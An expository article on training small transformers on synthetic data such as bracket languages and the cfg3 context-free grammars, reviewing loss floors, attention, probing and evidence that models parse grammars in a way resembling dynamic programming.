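# Synthetic datasets for studying how attention models learn: grammars, induction heads and Boolean circuits

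## Why researchers train small attention models on artificial data

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. Most language models today are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The large ones train on trillions of tokens of text. Nobody has fully described the regularities in that text, so nobody can say exactly what a model should have learned from it.

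Some researchers write a short program that generates strings according to rules they choose, train a small transformer on the strings, and then examine what the trained network computes. Three kinds of data are common in this work. The first is strings from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that rewrite single symbols into sequences of symbols, giving every string a tree structure. The second is sequences in which copying from earlier in the input helps the model predict what comes next. The third is Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates for the model to evaluate.

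### Next-token prediction and its floor

During training, the model reads a sequence and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when $p = 1$ and 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when $p = 1/2$. Training changes the weights, the numbers that define the network, in small steps that lower the average loss.

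The lowest average loss a model can achieve equals the conditional entropy of the source, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when the source's rules and all previous tokens are known. If the source picks each token by tossing a fair coin, for example, the best possible predictor gives each side probability 1/2, and its average loss stays at 0.69 nats however long it trains. Researchers can often calculate this minimum for artificial data, but they can only estimate it for English.

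### One attention head, worked through

A transformer first turns each token into a vector. Every position then has a running vector, the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. A layer usually has several attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so only the heads can move information between positions.

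A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at one position, compared with the keys at the others, settles how much to take from each; the values are what the head takes. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

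In the three-token sequence "dog bit man", a head with $d_k = 4$ might have the query (2, 0, 2, 0) at "man" and the keys (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0) at the three positions. The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2, and dividing them by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. The softmax raises $e$ to each score (7.39, 1 and 2.72) and divides by the total, 11.11, to give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average is (0.91, 0.33). The head multiplies this average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "man". Because the added information comes mostly from "dog", researchers say that the third position "attends to" the first.

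Models that generate text also need a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Later tokens then get zero weight, so the model cannot use the token it has to predict.

The number of layers limits what such a network can do. Elhage and colleagues showed that a model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which. A model with one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks can also use one earlier token to adjust its prediction. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to be predicted, appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

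A trained transformer can answer a question using associations stored in its weights during training (in-weights learning) or information in its input, without any change to the weights (in-context learning). *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests in-weights learning with an artificial task in which the model sees each of many invented biographies 100 times during training, and the test measures how many bits of them it retained. A later part of the series (Allen-Zhu, 2026) isolates in-context learning. The input gives the birth years of five people with random names and then asks for one of the years, so memory of the training text doesn't help.

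### What a generator with known rules buys

Here, a synthetic dataset means a generator, which is a set of rules with probabilities, plus settings that make the strings harder or easier. Bracket languages are the oldest standard example. Dyck-$n$ consists of all well-balanced strings over $n$ types of bracket pair, so "[ { } ]" belongs to Dyck-2 and "[ { ] }" does not. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) generated Dyck-2 with four rules, each with probability 0.25, that replace a symbol S with [S], {S}, SS or nothing. Adding bracket types or requiring longer or more deeply nested strings raises the difficulty.

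Knowing the floor on the loss, the lowest average loss any model can reach, lets researchers compare tasks that have different floors. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) uses pairs of random eight-character strings in which $K$ different strings A all map to the same string B. Going from A to B, there is one right answer and the floor is 0. Going from B to A, there are $K$ equally good answers and the floor is $\log K$, or 1.61 nats for $K = 5$. A pretrained GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) trained further on these pairs reached a loss of 1.41 forwards and 3.08 backwards. Subtracting the floor leaves an excess loss of 1.47 backwards, which removes nearly the whole difference between the two directions. When the same network was trained from random weights, a gap remained after subtraction, with an excess loss of 0.91 nats forwards and 2.07 backwards.

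Artificial data also let researchers change one property and hold the rest fixed. With natural text, according to *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), researchers can measure after training when a model learned each token, but they cannot easily change the distribution that produced the text.

Changing one property of an artificial dataset can also change another. Sahasrabudhe kept the number of pairs at 40,000, so raising $K$ from 1 to 5 also cut the number of distinct B strings from 40,000 to 8,000. The forward excess loss of the transformer trained from scratch fell from 3.60 to 0.91, although the forward floor did not change. Some of the gap between directions may therefore come from how often targets repeat.

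Someone who writes a data generator's rules may not know all the statistics of its output. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a hidden regularity in an existing dataset of logical formulas, where the task is to find truth values that make a formula true. The formulas, drawn as trees, leaned to one side. Models trained on them lost at least 25% in accuracy on inverted trees, and the researchers had to rebalance the data before they could trust any other comparison.

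Researchers can also generate new test data with little effort, though random sampling doesn't guarantee that the data are absent from training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) test their models on the first 50 symbols of newly sampled strings, and call the chance that training already contained such a prefix "negligible". To guarantee that test examples are new, researchers have to withhold something from training on purpose. Langedijk and colleagues did this by rewriting the training formulas so that, for example, NOT never applied directly to an OR. Some languages also have too few strings to supply new examples. In *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) point out that the language of strings with equal runs of a's, b's and c's, in that order, has exactly one string for each run length.

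Small models trained on artificial data are also cheaper to study. According to Allen-Zhu's 2026 figures, one run on his artificial tasks takes about 10 to 128 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text takes about 40,000 hours on the faster H200, which costs roughly $100,000. His 64 large runs used more than a million chip-hours, enough for 10,000 or more small ones. Small runs are therefore easier to repeat, which matters because training is noisy. Allen-Zhu found in 2025 that, at the scale universities can usually afford, changing the random starting point or data order can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, more than many of the differences researchers hope to detect.

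Results from artificial tasks are known to hold only for those tasks until someone tests them elsewhere. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) mixed 27 such tasks into training on Python code. The tasks that models learned most easily were not the ones that most improved performance on the downstream target. By contrast, Allen-Zhu's 2026 runs largely confirmed predictions about network design made from models with fewer than 100 million parameters, although he was testing his own predictions.

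### Comparing the model's internals with a known algorithm

Researchers need a description of a computation before they can argue that a network carries it out. Allen-Zhu and Li use grammars mainly for this reason, because textbooks contain several algorithms for parsing a grammar, while for most of the impressive skills of large models no one knows an algorithm, other than the model itself, to compare against.

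The textbook algorithm for matching brackets uses a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top, each closing bracket removes the top one, and the bracket then on top determines which closing bracket may come next. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether networks work like a stack by checking whether a closing bracket attends most strongly to the last unmatched opening bracket. They trained two small networks that differed only in whether a special starting symbol preceded each string. In the network with the symbol, attention matched the stack perfectly on strings as long as those in training. In the other network, the match on Dyck-2 was almost zero, yet accuracy at those lengths was close to perfect. This network had evidently found another way to get the right answers, but it broke down on longer strings.

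Researchers can inspect attention weights directly, but most of what a network computes is in vectors of hundreds of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. To study these vectors, researchers usually train a probe, a simple and often linear classifier that predicts a known property from them. For a bracket string, the property might be the current nesting depth. The generator records the true depth at every position, so researchers don't have to label the data by hand. A probe can learn to compute part of the property itself, so careful researchers repeat the test on an untrained network and report the difference.

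Even a probe with perfect accuracy only establishes that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation, since the model may make no use of what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, put this to the test on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They removed a property such as part of speech from the model's vectors and measured how much its word predictions suffered. In the simplest case, where the probe reads the property along a single direction $w$, removal means subtracting the part of the vector $h$ that lies along it:

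$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

How well a probe could read a property turned out not to correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

Probes and attention patterns provide only correlational evidence, and causal evidence requires an intervention. Ablation removes the output of a component, such as one attention head, to see what goes wrong. Clamping holds chosen activations at set values, and researchers can do this throughout training to see what fails to develop. Activation patching copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while patching tests whether it is sufficient. The evidence for stack-like attention in the bracket networks is strong, with accuracy and agreement with the stack correlating at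 about 0.9 across string lengths, but it is only correlational because Ebrahimi and colleagues did not disable the head in question.

Interventions can also mislead researchers. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews earlier studies, which found that a model could sometimes still recover information that an intervention should have removed, or that most of the effect came from damage to other, correlated properties. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to use pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest. Such pairs are laborious to collect from natural text, but a data generator can often produce them on demand.

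### From brackets to the three families

Researchers began training networks on small formal languages in about 1990, well before the transformer, starting with Jeffrey Elman. They used recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. A network only has to count if the strings contain one type of bracket, but with two or more it must keep track of which bracket was opened last. By 2018 several groups had found that recurrent networks did this poorly when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved, under certain assumptions, that attention networks must fail on long enough strings of Dyck-2, the language of balanced brackets of two types. The same year, Ebrahimi and colleagues published experiments with networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. Their better attention network got 93% of Dyck-2 strings of 76 to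 100 symbols entirely right, but 59% of those of 102 to 126 symbols. The best LSTM, a recurrent network with a more durable memory, got 73% of the longer strings right. In 2021 Yao and colleagues proved that attention is enough if nesting depth has a fixed limit. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld had transformers recognise strings made of one word written twice, and accuracy fell from 99.5% to about 51%, near chance, when the word was one letter longer than any in training.

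Most of these studies tested whether a network can learn a language at all. From 2021, more of the work was on how networks learn, and researchers changed their data to suit. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers of at most two layers and found induction heads. Sequences that reward copying then became a standard way to produce these heads and watch them form. Allen-Zhu and Li considered brackets too easy because a reader can match them locally without planning ahead, so they designed the cfg3 family of grammars, whose strings are hundreds of symbols long and ambiguous until one considers the whole string. Boolean circuits are similar to the logical formulas that Langedijk and colleagues used, but the model receives the input bits and has to compute the output.

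## How context-free grammar datasets are built and how well models learn them

A context-free grammar has two kinds of symbol: terminals, which appear in the finished string, and nonterminals, which are placeholders. The generator starts every string from the same nonterminal, the root, and applies rules that rewrite nonterminals until only terminals remain. The grammar is "context-free" because a rule can rewrite a nonterminal regardless of the symbols around it. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule also has a probability. The formal definition in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) requires the probabilities of all the rules for one nonterminal to add up to 1. The four-rule generator for Dyck-2 is a small context-free grammar, with S as its only nonterminal and the four brackets as its terminals.

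### The cfg3 generator

Allen-Zhu and Li designed the cfg3 grammars so that one symbol can depend on another hundreds of positions earlier. The main grammars have seven levels. Level 1 contains only the root, levels 2 to 6 have three nonterminals each, and level 7 has the terminals 1, 2 and 3. No symbol belongs to more than one level, and every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level.

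To make a string, the program picks one of the root's rules uniformly at random. It then replaces each symbol in the resulting sequence using one of that symbol's rules, picked the same way, and repeats this at each level. After six rounds only terminals are left. Each round at least doubles and at most triples the length, so a string has between $2^6 = 64$ and $3^6 = 729$ symbols. The program also records each terminal's ancestor nonterminal at every level, to use as labels for probes.

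The rules make short stretches of a string ambiguous. One of the grammars includes the rules 7→221, 8→331, 8→12, 9→33 and 9→11. A string that begins with 33112 could be split as 331|12, which is two 8s, or as 33|11|2…, which is two 9s and the start of a 7. With these five rules, the correct split depends on the next symbols. It is 33|11|221 if they are 21, and 331|12|221 if they are 221. The same ambiguity occurs one level up, where the pair 8 8 can be all of the symbol 11 (by the rule 11→88) or the first two parts of the symbol 12 (by 12→889).

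The standard way to check whether a string is valid under a grammar is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The program fills in a table that records whether each nonterminal could have produced each stretch of the string, starting with short stretches and combining them into longer ones. The string is valid if the root could have produced all of it.

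Allen-Zhu and Li vary the difficulty mainly by changing the number of rules per nonterminal. In cfg3b, the easiest of the five main grammars, each nonterminal has two rules, and neighbouring symbols within a rule always differ. The grammar cfg3i also has two rules per nonterminal but allows neighbouring symbols to be the same. Nonterminals have two or three rules in cfg3h, three in cfg3g, and three or four in cfg3f, the hardest. Three symbols can form 36 pairs and triples. At each level below the root, cfg3b has rules for six of these and cfg3f for about nine to twelve, so an incorrect split of a string is more likely to match a rule by chance in cfg3f.

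More symbols, however, make a grammar easier. The family also includes cfg3e1 and cfg3e2, which have up to 81 and 27 symbols per level, respectively. With so many symbols, a given pair of neighbours seldom fits more than one rule, so a parser can work from local clues.

### Why the researchers did not use an English grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried an English grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with parse trees drawn by linguists. The grammar's terminals are word classes, such as "plural noun", rather than words. They dropped every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left 156 rules and 44 symbols.

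A transformer with 135,000 parameters generated valid strings from the English grammar about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. In contrast, transformers much smaller than GPT-2 small, which has 86 million parameters in this set-up, could not learn cfg3f. The English grammar is easier because its strings average only 28 symbols and neighbouring word classes often reveal the structure. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective has to be part of an adjective phrase. This made the grammar too easy for Allen-Zhu and Li, who wanted to find out how a network handles a hard parsing problem.

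The pruning partly explains why the grammar was easy to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the rare rules to keep their validity checks fast, but they note that rare rules require larger networks and longer training. The result for the 135,000-parameter model therefore applies to common English sentence patterns, not to all of English syntax.

### Three ways to score a model

For each grammar, Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers about the size of GPT-2 small from random weights. They joined freshly generated strings end to end, cut the result into windows of 512 symbols, and trained on 4.9 billion symbols. They reached similar conclusions with a fixed training set of 100 million symbols.

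Their first score is completion accuracy. The network receives either the first 50 symbols of a new string or only a start marker, and generates the rest by sampling from its predicted probabilities. Dynamic programming is then used to check whether the whole string is valid. A single wrong symbol among hundreds can make it invalid. A random string is almost never valid, even though cfg3f probably has more than $10^{80}$ valid strings.

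A network could get perfect accuracy by memorising a few valid strings, so Allen-Zhu and Li also measured how diverse its output was. They estimated the output's entropy, which is $k$ bits for a source that chooses evenly among $2^k$ strings. They also used the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. By the same reasoning, if $M$ randomly generated strings include no repeats, the network can probably produce at least on the order of $M^2$ different strings.

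With $M = 20{,}000$, that comes to about 400 million. Even if the final strings were all distinct, a network could have memorised a few sequences of level-6 symbols and varied only the terminals below them. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore parsed the generated strings and also looked for repeats at the intermediate levels. For cfg3f, they found diversity on the order of $M^2$ in the level-5 sequences that descend from the root. That is more sequences than the network has parameters, so it can't have stored them one by one.

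The strictest score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the network's probabilities with the true ones at every position. If $p^*$ is the true probability of the next symbol and $p$ is the network's, the divergence at position $i$ is

$$\sum_t p^*(t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\log\frac{p^*(t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{p(t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})},$$

where $t$ runs over the three terminals and the end marker. Allen-Zhu and Li averaged this over all positions in 20,000 strings. The result is 0 if the network matches the grammar exactly, and otherwise it equals the network's average excess loss above the floor.

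### Results, and the effect of positional encoding

Attention on its own ignores word order, so a transformer needs some way to represent position. The original GPT-2 design uses absolute positions, adding a learned vector for each position in the window to the vector of the token there. Relative attention instead adjusts each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so their dot product also depends on the distance between them.

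Allen-Zhu and Li compared these three designs with two weakened ones. In the "distance only" network, the attention weights depend only on how far apart two positions are, not on the tokens there. In the "uniform" network, the attention weights are fixed and only the other parts of the network are trained. Each of its eight heads takes a plain average over a fixed number of previous positions, from 1 to 255 depending on the head. The table gives the KL divergence per symbol, with the easiest grammar at the top.

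| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median length | Absolute | Relative | Rotary | Distance only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2 (neighbours differ) | 278 | 0.00008 | 0.00011 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 | 0.00024 | 0.00014 | 0.00028 | 0.00015 | 0.00021 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 | 0.00078 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 0.00027 | 0.00036 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 | 0.00450 | 0.00034 | 0.00047 | 0.00058 | 0.00069 |
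| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 | 0.00455 | 0.00043 | 0.00060 | 0.00093 | 0.00112 |

All five networks learned the easier grammars well. On cfg3f, the divergence was more than ten times as high with absolute positions as with relative attention. Both divergences are small per symbol, but they add up over a whole string. A network's chance of generating a valid string is at least $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the total divergence over the string. For a string of 250 symbols, this lower bound is about 32% with absolute positions and about 90% with relative attention. The actual accuracy can be higher, because some of the divergence may come from wrong probabilities among valid symbols.

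The entropies are consistent with this. The true entropy of cfg3f is 268 bits. The output of the network with absolute positions had an entropy of 275 bits, while the other four had between 269 and 272. One would expect excess entropy from a network that gives some probability to invalid strings.

In the table, the uniform network had about a quarter of the original design's divergence on cfg3f, which is surprising because the uniform network's attention cannot respond to the input. One likely reason is that the researchers cut the training windows at random points. Position 200 in a window could therefore be anywhere in a string, and only distances between symbols carry information. The uniform network has distances built in, while the original design has to work them out from absolute positions.

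The comparison has some weaknesses. The uniform network was wider than the others, with vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so the attention design was not the only difference. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each network only once, so the difference between 0.00043 and 0.00060 might be noise, though a tenfold gap is unlikely to be. They acknowledge that both weakened designs do much worse on ordinary text, so the success of fixed attention is specific to these grammars.

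In the 2025 version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li credit this result with motivating Canon layers, small additions to a network that Allen-Zhu describes as computing weighted sums of the vectors of nearby tokens. Allen-Zhu found in 2025 that, with Canon layers, applying rotary encoding to only a quarter of each vector worked better than applying it to all or none. Removing positional encoding entirely hurt performance only on the grammar task, which relies more on distances. Even with Canon layers, the networks did not fully solve a harder grammar called cfg3k. In 2026, Allen-Zhu also found that the quarter-rotary design helped models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on real text, handle inputs longer than those in training.

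### Adding a vocabulary

Natural language has thousands of words but far fewer word classes, and a language model isn't told which class each word belongs to. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this with implicit grammars. They generated a string from cfg3i, then replaced each terminal with a token drawn at random from that terminal's "bag", as one might replace "noun" with a particular noun, and the network received only the tokens.

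The researchers made eight versions, with 90 or 300 tokens, separate or overlapping bags, and equal or unequal token probabilities. When the 90 tokens were in separate bags, all five networks produced valid strings at least 98% of the time. After training, tokens from the same bag had similar embeddings (the vectors the network first uses to represent them), so the network had recovered the hidden classes and stored them in the embeddings.

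When bags overlap, a token can belong to more than one, much as the English word "run" can be a noun or a verb. With 90 tokens in overlapping bags, accuracy fell to between 70% and 75% for the network with absolute positions, while relative attention still reached 92% to 98%. With 300 tokens, every network scored at least 99.7%. These results show that adding a small vocabulary sometimes makes a grammar harder to learn, at least for the original GPT-2 design, although Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adding a vocabulary doesn't.

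### Completing a damaged string

Real text includes mistakes, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested what happens when the beginning of a string contains errors. Each symbol in the prefix had a 15% chance of being replaced by a random terminal. Since the random terminal matches the original a third of the time, about five symbols in a 50-symbol prefix change. A completion counted as correct if it was a valid ending for the original prefix.

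Networks trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30% of the time. The researchers then trained others on data with deliberate errors, which they introduced in one of three ways:

- Replacing 15% of terminals at random raised accuracy on damaged prefixes to about 79%.
- Replacing 10% of the level-6 nonterminals at random, before generating the terminals below them, raised it to about 82%.
- Replacing 5% of the level-6 nonterminals according to a fixed pattern raised it to about 60%.

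It was enough to introduce errors into 10% of the training strings. Introducing them into every string gave about the same benefit.

These accuracies depend on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the program samples from the network's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable symbol. The high scores were measured at low temperatures. At temperature 1, networks trained on partly faulty data behaved as if they had two modes, mostly continuing correctly after a correct prefix but always making further mistakes after a damaged one. With no prefix, they produced faulty strings about as often as these had occurred in training.

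Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch", but it is also what accurate prediction would produce on such data. In training, a string with errors near the beginning usually had more errors later, so a network that matches the training distribution should continue a faulty string with more faults. Any particular error is still less likely than the correct symbol, so choosing the most probable symbol each time tends to give a correct ending. This also explains why the low-temperature scores stayed high even when every training string had been exposed to errors. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that Llama and GPT-3, which were trained on natural text, also tend to continue ungrammatical prompts ungrammatically at high temperatures, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

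### What the design leaves out of natural language

Since every cfg3 rule leads one level down, no symbol can contain another copy of itself, and each grammar has a finite number of strings. In English, by contrast, a noun phrase can contain a clause that contains another noun phrase, with no fixed limit on the nesting. A network with twelve layers could in principle work through the levels of a cfg3 grammar one at a time. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) includes a proof along these lines, in which attention heads combine the symbols of one level into those of the level above, layer by layer. Its bounds imply that the network does not have to grow exponentially to handle such grammars.

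According to *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (Li, White and colleagues, 2024), transformers cannot model many context-free language tasks. The fixed depth of cfg3 also helps reconcile this claim with the cfg3 results, because a network can fail on tasks with unlimited nesting and still do well on a grammar that stops at seven levels.

To make their trees less regular, Allen-Zhu and Li added 15 grammars in which some rules replace a symbol with just one other symbol, so branches can differ in depth. The networks learned these almost perfectly too, especially with relative or rotary encoding. In ten of the 15, a string can have more than one valid parse, as "I saw the man with the telescope" does in English. All 15 still have a maximum depth of 7 or 11 levels.

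Equal rule probabilities are another simplification. In English, some constructions are very common and many others are rare. Even after pruning, the Penn Treebank grammar has 65 rules for noun phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li excluded very unlikely rules because a network that has only half learned them is harder to analyse. They report that their results also hold when probabilities are moderately unequal. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart study a more realistic imbalance, in which rule probabilities follow a power law. Several theories of how model performance improves with scale depend on power-law distributions.

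Context-free grammars may also be unable to generate some patterns in natural language. Li and colleagues note that researchers believe natural languages to be mildly context-sensitive. That class includes patterns such as one word written twice, which no context-free grammar can generate for words of unlimited length. Even a context-free grammar that gets the structure right captures little about which words go together. The implicit grammars sample each token without regard to the others, so an English version would produce "she drank the granite" as often as "she drank the water" if the two nouns were equally common.

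## What a trained model represents when it has learned a grammar

A network that generates valid cfg3f strings must somehow track a parse tree that never appears in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that it uses something like dynamic programming, which checks whether a string fits the grammar by filling in a table. Their evidence comes from the network's internal vectors and attention weights, and other researchers have since shown that both can easily mislead.

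### Parsing by dynamic programming

The algorithm's table has an entry DP(*i*, *j*, *a*) for each stretch and symbol, which is true if *a* can generate the symbols from position *i* + 1 to position *j*. A terminal generates only itself, so the one-symbol entries are immediate. For a nonterminal whose rules have two symbols on the right, the recurrence is

$$\text{DP}(i,j,a)=\bigvee_{a\to bc}\;\bigvee_{i<k<j}\text{DP}(i,k,b)\wedge\text{DP}(k,j,c).$$

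The symbol *a* generates a stretch if it has a rule *a*→*bc* and the stretch can be cut at some point *k* so that *b* generates the first part and *c* generates the second. A rule with three symbols on the right needs two cut points.

As an example, take the string 33112 and five rules from a cfg3 grammar with root symbol 11: 8→331, 8→12, 9→33, 9→11 and 11→88. Each cell below contains the symbol that generates the substring from position *i* + 1 through position *j*.

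| | *j* = 1 | *j* = 2 | *j* = 3 | *j* = 4 | *j* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* = 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | none | 11 |
| *i* = 1 | | 3 | none | none | none |
| *i* = 2 | | | 1 | 9 | none |
| *i* = 3 | | | | 1 | 8 |
| *i* = 4 | | | | | 2 |

Among the pairs, 33 and 11 each match a 9, and 12 matches an 8. The only triple that matches is 331, which is also an 8. No four-symbol stretch matches anything. The whole string is valid because cutting it after position 3 gives 331 and 12, which are both 8s, and the root can become 88. The two 9s are correct entries, but neither is part of the finished tree.

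A string of *n* symbols has about *n*²/2 stretches, each with up to *n* cut points, so the running time grows as *n*³. Three-symbol rules would raise this to *n*⁴, but splitting each into two-symbol rules avoids the increase.

Generating a string requires a second table, DP₂(*j*, *a*), which records whether *a* may follow the first *j* symbols. If *b*→*ca* is a rule, *b* may follow the first *i* symbols, and *c* generates symbols *i*+1 through *j*, then *a* may follow the first *j* symbols. In the example, the root can become 88 and the first 8 can generate 331, so another 8 may follow 331, and the next terminal is a 3 or a 1. To match the grammar's distribution, a generator stores probabilities in this table instead of true and false.

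### Reading the tree from the hidden vectors

A constituent is a stretch of the string that came from a single nonterminal. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the last layer's vectors encode two facts about each symbol at every level of the tree: its ancestor, and whether it is the last symbol in that ancestor's constituent. These two facts determine every table entry that belongs to the true tree. If a constituent of type *a* ends at *j*, and the one before it at the same level ends at *i*, then DP(*i*, *j*, *a*) is true.

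A probe that used only the vector at one position would often fail for a reason unrelated to the network's skill. At the first symbol of a constituent, the network has not yet received the rest, and the ancestor may still be undecided. The researchers therefore let the probe combine vectors from the whole string. Its prediction for position *i* is

$$G_i(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_{k} w_{r,i\to k}\,f_r(E_k(x)),\qquad w_{r,i\to k}=\frac{\exp(\langle P_{i,r},P_{k,r}\rangle)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\langle P_{i,r},P_{k',r}\rangle)}.$$

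Here $E_k(x)$ is the network's vector at position *k*, each $f_r$ is a linear function that gives every nonterminal a score, and the $P$ are learned position vectors. The weights $w$ depend on the positions, not on the symbols there, so the probe is still linear in the network's vectors.

The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy at predicting ancestors in cfg3f. Level 6 is just above the terminals and level 2 is just below the root. DeBERTa is a bidirectional transformer trained to fill in masked symbols. The untrained network has relative attention and random weights.

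| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Training adds information about the tree, but the amount depends on the level. With relative attention, the gain over the untrained network is 50 percentage points at level 4 and 25 at level 2. The untrained network probably does well near the root because a string has only two or three constituents there, so a symbol's position reveals a lot about its ancestor. On cfg3h, the untrained network reaches 92.8% at level 2, compared with 100% for the trained networks.

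The scores for finding the ends of constituents need even more careful interpretation. At level 2 of cfg3f, the probe scores 99.7% on the trained GPT-2 with absolute positions and 99.4% on the untrained network. Only two or three symbols in a string of about 250 end a constituent at that level, so a probe that always predicted "no" would score about 99%. Level 5 is a better test, and there the probe scores 98.3% on the trained network and 85.6% on the untrained one.

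DeBERTa does better than the GPT-2 networks at levels 4 and 5 but worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li expected this, because a model can usually fill in a masked symbol from the 20 or so symbols around it without working out the larger structure.

They then restricted the probe to the vector at a single position, or to that vector and its two neighbours. In the GPT-2 networks, the probe could accurately identify a constituent's type at the position where the constituent ends. A left-to-right parser should also have determined the type by that point, because it has just read the constituent's last symbol. The probe could identify ancestors closer to the root only in the deeper layers. In DeBERTa, the vectors at the ends of large constituents did not contain this information.

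### Attention between the ends of constituents

Dynamic programming also has to combine entries. In the worked example, the entry for the whole string depends on the 8 that ends at position 3 and the 8 that ends at position 5. If a network keeps each result where the constituent ends, a head at position 5 has to fetch information from position 3, where the previous constituent at the same level ends.

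Attention weights alone can't show that heads do this. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the weights depend mostly on the distance between two positions, with some heads favouring short distances and others long ones. A head that simply favours nearby positions would also favour nearby constituent ends. For each head, the researchers therefore subtracted the average weight at the same distance:

$$B_{j\to i}(x)=A_{j\to i}(x)-\bar A_{j-i}.$$

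If a head gives the symbol four places back a weight of 0.10 on average and 0.16 in one case, then $B$ is 0.06 in that case.

After this correction, the heads still favoured positions where a constituent ends, and the preference dropped quickly one position to either side. It was strongest when the attending position was also a constituent end, and it weakened as the number of constituents between the two positions grew. The heads also favoured attention across levels, from the end of a small constituent to the nearest end of a larger one. The second table, for generation, would require this kind of attention.

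### Does this amount to dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li call their results strong evidence that these networks "largely mimic dynamic programming". They also say it is nearly impossible to identify which version a network uses, because a program can fill in the same table in an enormous number of orders. Having so many possible versions makes the claim hard to refute. The probes test for entries in the true tree, which any correct parser must find. Dynamic programming differs from a parser that keeps a single best guess because its table also holds candidates that are not in the true tree, such as the two 9s in 33112. Finding those 9s in the vectors at positions 2 and 4 would help distinguish the two methods.

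The uniform-attention network is a more serious problem for the part of the argument about attention. Its attention is fixed, so it cannot favour the ends of constituents, yet the probe does as well on it as on the network with relative attention. The uniform-attention network's predictions on cfg3f are somewhat worse, so attention that responds to the input probably helps prediction, but a network evidently doesn't need it to represent the tree.

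This doesn't rule out dynamic programming, because a network can do it without attention between constituent ends. The hand-built transformer in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* runs the bottom-up algorithm using attention that depends only on position and feed-forward blocks that apply the rules. Finding attention between constituent ends is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a network runs. Since probes and attention maps are only correlational, a more direct test would be to disable the heads that attend most strongly to constituent ends and check whether the errors are the ones a broken dynamic programming table would cause.

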